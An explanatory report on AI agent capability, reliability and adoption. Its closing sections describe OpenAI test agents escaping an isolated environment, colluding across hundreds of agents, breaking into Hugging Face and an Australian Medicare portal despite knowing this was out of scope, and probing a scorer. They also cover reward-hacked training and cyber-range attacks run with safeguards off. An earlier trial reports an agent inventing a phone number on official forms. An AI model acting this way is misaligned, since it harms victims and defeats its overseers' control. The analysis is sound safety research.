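Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other data, including tests of self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

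### The main values and how fast they grow

The first four values below come from the table METR (2026) published in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks. The last two come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
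| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can affect the estimates more. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and more than 50% longer on the revised ones.

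Three estimates of the growth rate are in circulation. Small differences in doubling time make a large difference within a year or two:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | METR's first paper, models since 2019 | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| About 4 months | Later readings by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | 8 times | 13 months |
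| 89 days | METR's revised tasks, models since 2024 | 17 times | 10 months |

These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, success rates and tasks. The seven-month figure averages recent years with a slower early period, and the first paper said growth might have sped up since 2024. The UK institute's estimate of 4.2 months is for the 80% horizon. The 89-day figure depends on the new tasks, since the old ones gave 109 days for the same period. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, so a few models can shift the trend.

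About four months seems a reasonable middle estimate for recent progress. The seven-month figure is too slow for the period since 2024, and the 89-day figure is rather sensitive to the choice of tasks. The four-month pace may not last. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' spending on computing that spending on it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

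METR's tasks can no longer settle the question. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve. Estimates were already imprecise at shorter lengths. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

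The figure for Mythos is therefore best read as a minimum. METR published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider its figures robust. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures a different quantity, the length of task the model can complete without writing out its reasoning. The result was probably 15 to 40 minutes, about what the same researchers had expected by the end of the decade. Astra came close to the limit of that set of tasks too. The available tasks can therefore no longer measure progress reliably, just when evidence of a slowdown or a further acceleration would be most informative.

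### From half the time to nearly always

An airline wouldn't let an agent that succeeds half the time issue refunds unsupervised. How much later does the same task become dependable?

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would spoil the measurement. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

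The constant-error model, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every step, gives a rough estimate of how long agents take to become reliable at a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. A horizon must double about six times to grow 69-fold. If each doubling takes four months, agents would complete a given task 99% of the time about two years after they first complete it half the time.

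The measurements fit this model poorly. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. If one takes the curve that passes through those two points and extends it to 99%, the horizon comes to about seven seconds, and the delay grows to almost four years:

| Assumption, with a doubling every four months | Delay from 50% to 80% | Delay from 50% to 99% |
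|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 7 months | 2 years |
| Curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons | 14 months | 3.8 years |

These figures are illustrations, and the last one is especially unreliable because it extends a curve far beyond the data METR used to fit it, for a model with an unusually large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon was also very uncertain. If its true value were near the bottom of the confidence interval and the 80% horizon were correct, the ratio would be about 0.25, which is close to what constant error predicts. The delay also depends on the doubling time. With constant error, the two-year delay becomes 18 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and more than three and a half years if it doubles every seven months.

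The larger problem is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this can't reach 80% success just by making fewer slips, because about a third of the tasks are currently beyond it. Its developers have to find out why it fails them. The delay could end suddenly if a single bottleneck is responsible, but it could last much longer than the constant-error model implies if each failure has a different cause.

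Companies can also shorten the wait without improving the model, by letting it retry failed tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, its failures are independent, and a program can check every result. With up to three attempts, it will succeed 99.2% of the time. Retrying works for much of programming, but not for sending a payment or deleting a database, where the first mistake does the damage, or for the one-third of tasks on which GPT-5 failed every time.

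A delay of about two years would give organisations useful time to prepare for agents that do critical work unsupervised, but it would not hold back attackers who can tolerate repeated failures.

### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

METR's first paper attributes longer horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. This does not directly contradict the Princeton study, because the two papers define reliability differently. METR considers an agent more reliable if it makes fewer fatal errors on the way to finishing a task, while Rabanser and colleagues consider it more reliable if users can better predict what it will do, even if they predict that it will fail.

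If a company's tasks are arranged from easiest to hardest, an agent might always complete the easy ones, never complete the hardest, and sometimes complete those in a band in the middle. As the agent improves, the band moves towards harder tasks. The agent's time horizon gets longer, but its consistency score hardly changes if the band stays the same width.

METR's data on GPT-5 fit this picture. If, over six runs of each task, an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest, its outcome consistency must lie between 0.67 and 0.81. Most agents on the Princeton tracker fall in that range. So METR and the Princeton group may well be describing the same behaviour, and horizons can grow rapidly while consistency stays almost flat.

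Agents that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at a fixed job, such as changing airline bookings, should eventually become dependable at it. Flat consistency scores are therefore not a reason to expect that a particular occupation will stay safe from automation for many years. But if people respond to better agents by giving them harder work, they will keep encountering about as many unpredictable failures as before, with more at stake each time.

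Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would automatically be reliable. They agree that this is true of an agent that never fails. But they argue that two agents that do fail can have the same success rate and still differ in how predictably they fail, and that researchers will keep designing harder tests as agents improve. This is a good argument for measuring reliability separately from capability, but it doesn't show that reliability on today's tasks will improve slowly.

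Some of the Princeton findings limit what one can infer from METR's trend. METR gives its agents clear, complete instructions, so horizons could keep growing even if agents remained sensitive to wording. In the Princeton results, reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where agents have to navigate the open web. Together with METR's own results on messy tasks, this is evidence that progress is slower on tasks that nobody has structured for the agent, which is where the generalisation gap matters most.

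Neither group measures that gap directly, because neither fully tests people in the same way as AI. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* points out that people also fail more often as tasks get longer. METR times only the people who succeed, so an agent with a 50% success rate on day-long tasks could be further behind a skilled person than it seems, or hardly behind at all. The absurd number in the title comes from measuring horizons relative to human success, which can produce an almost unlimited horizon when an agent's success declines with task length no faster than people's does. That is a reason to distrust the calculation, but the point about human failure is fair. Rabanser and colleagues report no human scores for consistency either, and customer-service staff presumably give inconsistent answers too.

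The most useful missing measurement may be how well agents recognise their own failures on long tasks. The two-year delay estimate assumes that an agent must succeed 99% of the time before it can work unsupervised. If it succeeded 80% of the time and reliably flagged the other 20%, a company could hand over most of the work immediately and have staff handle the rest. Calibration improved a great deal in two years, possibly because developers trained for it. If they similarly improved agents' ability to tell successes from failures, much of the delay could disappear without any change in the success rate.

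## Open-world trials and systems in use

METR and the Princeton group mostly gave their agents tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer could score. Much real work is not like that, so some researchers have begun to give agents real jobs and observe what happens. There is also a growing record of AI systems in everyday use.

### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do. Benchmark tasks need exact specifications and automatic checks, which developers can also use to train models on similar tasks. Benchmarks also leave out much of the messiness of real work. For example, software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks.

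Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail a web task because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, even though it could have done the rest of the task. Evaluators running hundreds of tasks can't spend thousands of dollars on each, so they measure average performance on a small budget. For early warning, the best performance on a large budget matters more, because the same performance may soon cost much less.

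Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long task in a realistic setting, help it past incidental obstacles, and read the record of what it did. Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan and Toner, formed CRUX, a project to run such trials regularly.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which people and agents did tasks on normal websites and on versions that researchers had interfered with. The changes lowered the success rates of six agents by 18 to 28 percentage points. That was three to five times the drop for people on their second attempt, which implies a human drop of about six points.

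This is a rare direct comparison of human and AI robustness, but it probably exaggerates the difference. The people could remember how they had recovered the first time, while the agents' harness gave them no comparable memory. The researchers also set out to build tasks that agents would find hard.

### An iPhone app

In the first CRUX trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the other requirements, such as security certificates, a published privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

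The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

The agent made two significant errors. It couldn't find the login details it had been using, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and nobody noticed until later. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

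An agent that makes up facts on official forms would worry a company but not a spammer. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of human work and $50, and a spammer would have to do this only once to submit thousands of apps. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned Apple four weeks before they published.

### Larger projects

Agents have also completed much larger jobs when the goal was exact. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. The compiler could handle the core of the Linux operating system. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a framework for making websites, and reported 94% coverage of the original for $1,100.

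These projects suggest that agents do not always fail on long tasks. But both had a clear target, and the second relied heavily on tests and software that people had already built. Users also found faults that were missing from the headline results. One complaint, according to Kapoor and colleagues, was that the compiler could not handle "hello world", traditionally a beginner's first program, without extra setup. Other programmers found security weaknesses in the Next.js copy.

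Agents have had more trouble with loosely defined jobs. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it planned badly and gave excessive discounts. A later version was better at ordinary business, and Anthropic reported that it made a profit every week, but people could still trick it. In a separate exercise to find its weaknesses, Wall Street Journal journalists talked it into giving everything away.

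### Research with no answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do original research. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that analyse tables of data. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper on it. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

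Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the harness. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed before the trial had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

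The research itself was poor. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the kind of method it was looking for could not work.

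An AI reviewer read the agents' successive drafts and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the human reviewers gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A person with days left and a paper that kept failing review might well have tried something else. *Cognitive Dark Matter* calls this kind of self-monitoring metacognition and identifies it as a human advantage.

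Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. The new agent used more realistic data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also managed its budget badly, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the original agent had spent too little.

The trial has several weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

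The results are compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up work at Anthropic, where people still direct the research, but they are evidence that agents can't yet direct it themselves. That could change quickly if AI reviewers can reliably distinguish good research from bad, because developers could then use the reviewers' verdicts as a score for reinforcement learning. The trial doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

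### How much one or two trials can show

One success proves that an agent can do a job at least sometimes. It shows little about reliability, since even an agent that fails four times in five will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. Two failures are also weak evidence that an agent can't do the job. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and any failure might be caused by the harness or the budget.

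Researchers can learn more by reading the logs to find out why an agent failed. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar problems in all five of their runs, including two pilots, which is more persuasive than the two rejections alone. But the logs are too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (2026) examines one run from these trials that generated 13 million tokens, or fragments of text, 89% of them produced by sub-agents to which the main agent had delegated work. Researchers who read only part of such a log may also notice mainly the failures they expected.

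### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers many more jobs, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

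These are the main scores up to July 2026, with the number of projects that each percentage implies:

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an initial score of 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covered only 218 projects.

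The best score rose about sixfold in eight months. Some of the increase came from better conditions. Agents could spend up to $30 per project at launch, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also had a critic, a second agent that reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for changes. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, which also had a critic, so the model itself probably improved a good deal.

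Even so, Fable 5 failed on about 84% of projects. If a client spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. The client would also have to sort the good results from the bad. The economics would be much better if the client used AI only for the kinds of project it does well.

Bad results can be hard to spot. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from the human judges. AI judges that miss faults like these would make the gap appear to close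 faster than it does.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. Some digital art that would take a person hours takes agents minutes, but agents fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons therefore don't apply to this mixture of work, and a rapidly growing horizon in software is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do other remote jobs.

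The automation rate also doesn't measure the share of remote jobs that AI could take over. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a very high score would not imply that AI could do a whole job. For example, the index excludes projects that require talking to clients.

Researchers at Epoch AI have tested models on their own work, which is less self-contained. In February 2026, AI failed all three tasks that Anson Ho tried to hand over, including writing an article and moving another from Google Docs to Epoch's website. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger set of tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because models can earn a lot of partial credit before any of their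 work is good enough to use. A later report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models it covered met Epoch's standard for an employee.

These tests leave open whether AI improves gradually or in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers across over 6,000 work tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This is the best evidence here for gradual change. But the researchers included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so they would not have seen a jump caused by, say, better control of design software. A job could also change suddenly despite steady progress on its tasks, once the last bottleneck to automating it is removed.

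### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the main precedent for a gap that closes slowly. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google began its driverless-car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. But Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a safety driver until 2020, in the Phoenix area.

The cars could handle ordinary driving long before that. The difficulty was rare situations, together with the huge amount of driving needed to prove that the cars could cope with them. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, the chance of driving m million miles without a death would be:

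chance of no deaths = e^(−0.0109m)

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers, measured in deaths per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the power cut caused a spike in these requests. Remote support worked well for isolated problems but was much less effective when many cars had the same problem at once.

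Once Waymo's service worked, it grew quickly, from about 10,000 rides a week in the summer of 2023 to more than 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every four or five months. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo has an interest in that finding, and the distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. By September 2026 Uber was warning that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run, according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

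Driverless cars progressed slowly and then grew quickly, although from a very small base. In early 2025 Uber was handling nearly a thousand times as many trips worldwide as Waymo. Waymo also has to buy vehicles, prepare for each new city and satisfy regulators there. An equally dependable office agent would face fewer physical limits, because its developer could offer it to millions of customers without building a fleet. The 15 years before driverless cars worked well are therefore more reassuring than how fast they spread afterwards, but they are a useful guide to other AI only if it learns as inefficiently as the cars did.

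### Robots in the home

Household robots are much further behind than self-driving cars. Roads have lanes, signs and traffic laws, whereas every home has a different layout and different things on the floor. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it didn't know.

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research behind such machines. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. Others use world models, which predict the effects of a possible action. Mehta and colleagues report rapid progress in both, but robots still struggle with unfamiliar situations, long tasks and unstructured places. Skills learned on one robot also don't transfer easily to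 another with a different body.

They attribute part of the problem to researchers developing perception, action and prediction separately. If they are right, combining the three could improve several abilities at once, as a new training method can for language models. This is still a research proposal. Home robots also face the same limit on learning from mistakes as driverless cars do.

### Software output and company adoption

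AI has spread much faster in software development, but it has increased the amount of code written more than the amount of useful software delivered. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that AI was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

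Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how this could happen. If coding originally took about 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else, releases would rise by 30%. The real explanation is probably more complicated, because more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, and some of the extra code may be of little use.

Individuals have adopted AI faster than companies have. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question both times, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, it would take almost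 five more years to reach half of US firms.

Large companies are more likely than average to be scaling up AI agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of the firms surveyed reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit.

Freelance work has changed but has not simply disappeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports shifts in demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. OpenAI benefits from this optimistic picture, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't show how freelancers in other fields are doing.

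### Which delays would disappear?

If AI systems became as good as people at handling unfamiliar situations, only some of these delays would go away:

| Delay | Main cause | If the generalisation gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Years of practice for driverless cars | Weak generalisation | Much shorter |
| Proving that the cars are safe | Rare accidents and regulation | Still long |
| Staff checking an agent's work | Weak generalisation | Mostly gone |
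| Ten days for Apple to approve an app | Organisation | Unchanged |
| Deciding which software is worth making | Both | Partly remains |

Adoption surveys can't separate these causes. A firm that hasn't adopted agents may be waiting for more reliable ones, or for its lawyers to approve their use. One test is whether a skilled person new to the firm could do the job. If so, the organisation isn't the main obstacle.

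By that test, much of the delay in automating remote work comes from the limits of AI. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index needed only a brief and some files, and AI agents given the same material usually failed. Epoch's researchers were eager to hand over their tasks but couldn't find a model that met their standard. A model that closed the generalisation gap could do this kind of work almost immediately, without companies having to reorganise first.

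The software studies suggest that the delay comes more from organisations and customers, because a talented new programmer wouldn't speed up the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Still, some of the difference between how much code is written and how much software is released presumably comes from people checking AI's mistakes, and that part would shrink if AI made fewer of them.

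The two kinds of delay also overlap. Suppose agents need four more years to become reliable and a company needs five years to reorganise around them. If the company starts now, both will be done in five years instead of nine. Large firms already scaling up agents are doing some of this reorganising while the agents are still unreliable, so they could adopt reliable ones much faster than today's figures suggest.

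## Incidents and the spread of dangerous capabilities

An attacker may need only one success, so AI systems can do serious harm while they are still too unreliable for most ordinary work.

### One success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

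If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An attacker with time for ten attempts would therefore find it almost as useful as an agent that always works.

However, attempts on the same target are often not independent. Suppose three companies in ten have a weakness that the agent can always exploit, and the other seven have none. The agent's average success rate is 30%, but if it attacks one randomly chosen company ten times, the chance that any attempt succeeds is still 30%. OpenAI found a similar pattern in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts.

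A failed attempt can also alert the defenders. If each failure has a 50% chance of permanently locking the attacker out, the chance of success over ten attempts falls from 97% to 46%.

Criminals who only want money can avoid the first problem by attacking ten different companies. If 30% of companies are vulnerable, there is again about a 97% chance that at least one of the ten is. A spy who needs files from one particular ministry doesn't have that option. Defenders can reduce the criminals' chances too, if the first company to notice an attack quickly warns the others.

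### Simulated attacks on company networks

The 30% in this example matches a real test result. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a complete attack, which has 32 steps, would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten runs.

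In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten runs. AISI has since built harder networks, and in December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
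| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, so the improvement was probably real.

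The networks in the April and May tests had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. Each run also started afresh. If a company noticed the first attempt, ten attempts with a 30% chance each would have much less than a 97% chance of at least one success.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, or increasing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of almost six a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so AISI, like METR, was running out of tasks hard enough to measure progress.

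Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, took five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed.

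The result matters for the generalisation gap because AISI had not deliberately built in a weakness for the models to exploit. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models found routes that the designers had not intended. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which is much closer to handling an unfamiliar situation than following a known procedure is. However, the goal was exact, and a computer could check whether they had reached it.

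AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Zero Energy had automated protection but no human security team. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

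### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own models, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

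OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

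Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, worked out the connection the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down, fixed the weakness and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to communicate.

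The company therefore had more than six weeks between its first sighting and the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The extra time was of little use because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents' communication was significant.

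### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia went unnoticed for much longer. An OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

Government emails and text messages, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, make it possible to compare the timing with the Hugging Face case:

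| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI noticed or recorded it | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September |

In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, about four weeks after OpenAI had recorded the incident. It sent the warning to an email address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach.

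OpenAI found the case while reviewing billions of agent runs. Repetition matters for accidents as well as for deliberate attacks. If an agent did something like this once in a hundred million runs, a billion runs would produce about ten incidents.

### Strong ability, poorly learned limits, or both?

The Hugging Face agents clearly had strong technical abilities, since they found previously unknown flaws and broke into a working company. It is less obvious why they ignored their limits. They may not have recognised that the limits applied in an unfamiliar situation, or they may have known this and carried on anyway.

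The records support the second explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. So the agents recognised that the rule applied in a new situation but had not learned to obey it there.

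OpenAI's account of the agents' training suggests why. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program but found a way to copy it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs before the incident. The agents had generalised from what training rewarded, which was not always what OpenAI wanted. Context also mattered. In a later test, running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions in some cases reduced its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

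The agents also showed poor judgement. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test, but they didn't submit the answers, because they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

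Both explanations are therefore partly right. The agents were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but they had learned their limits badly and pursued a mistaken plan for days. This is strong evidence for the objection that AI can cause harm before it is dependably and generally competent.

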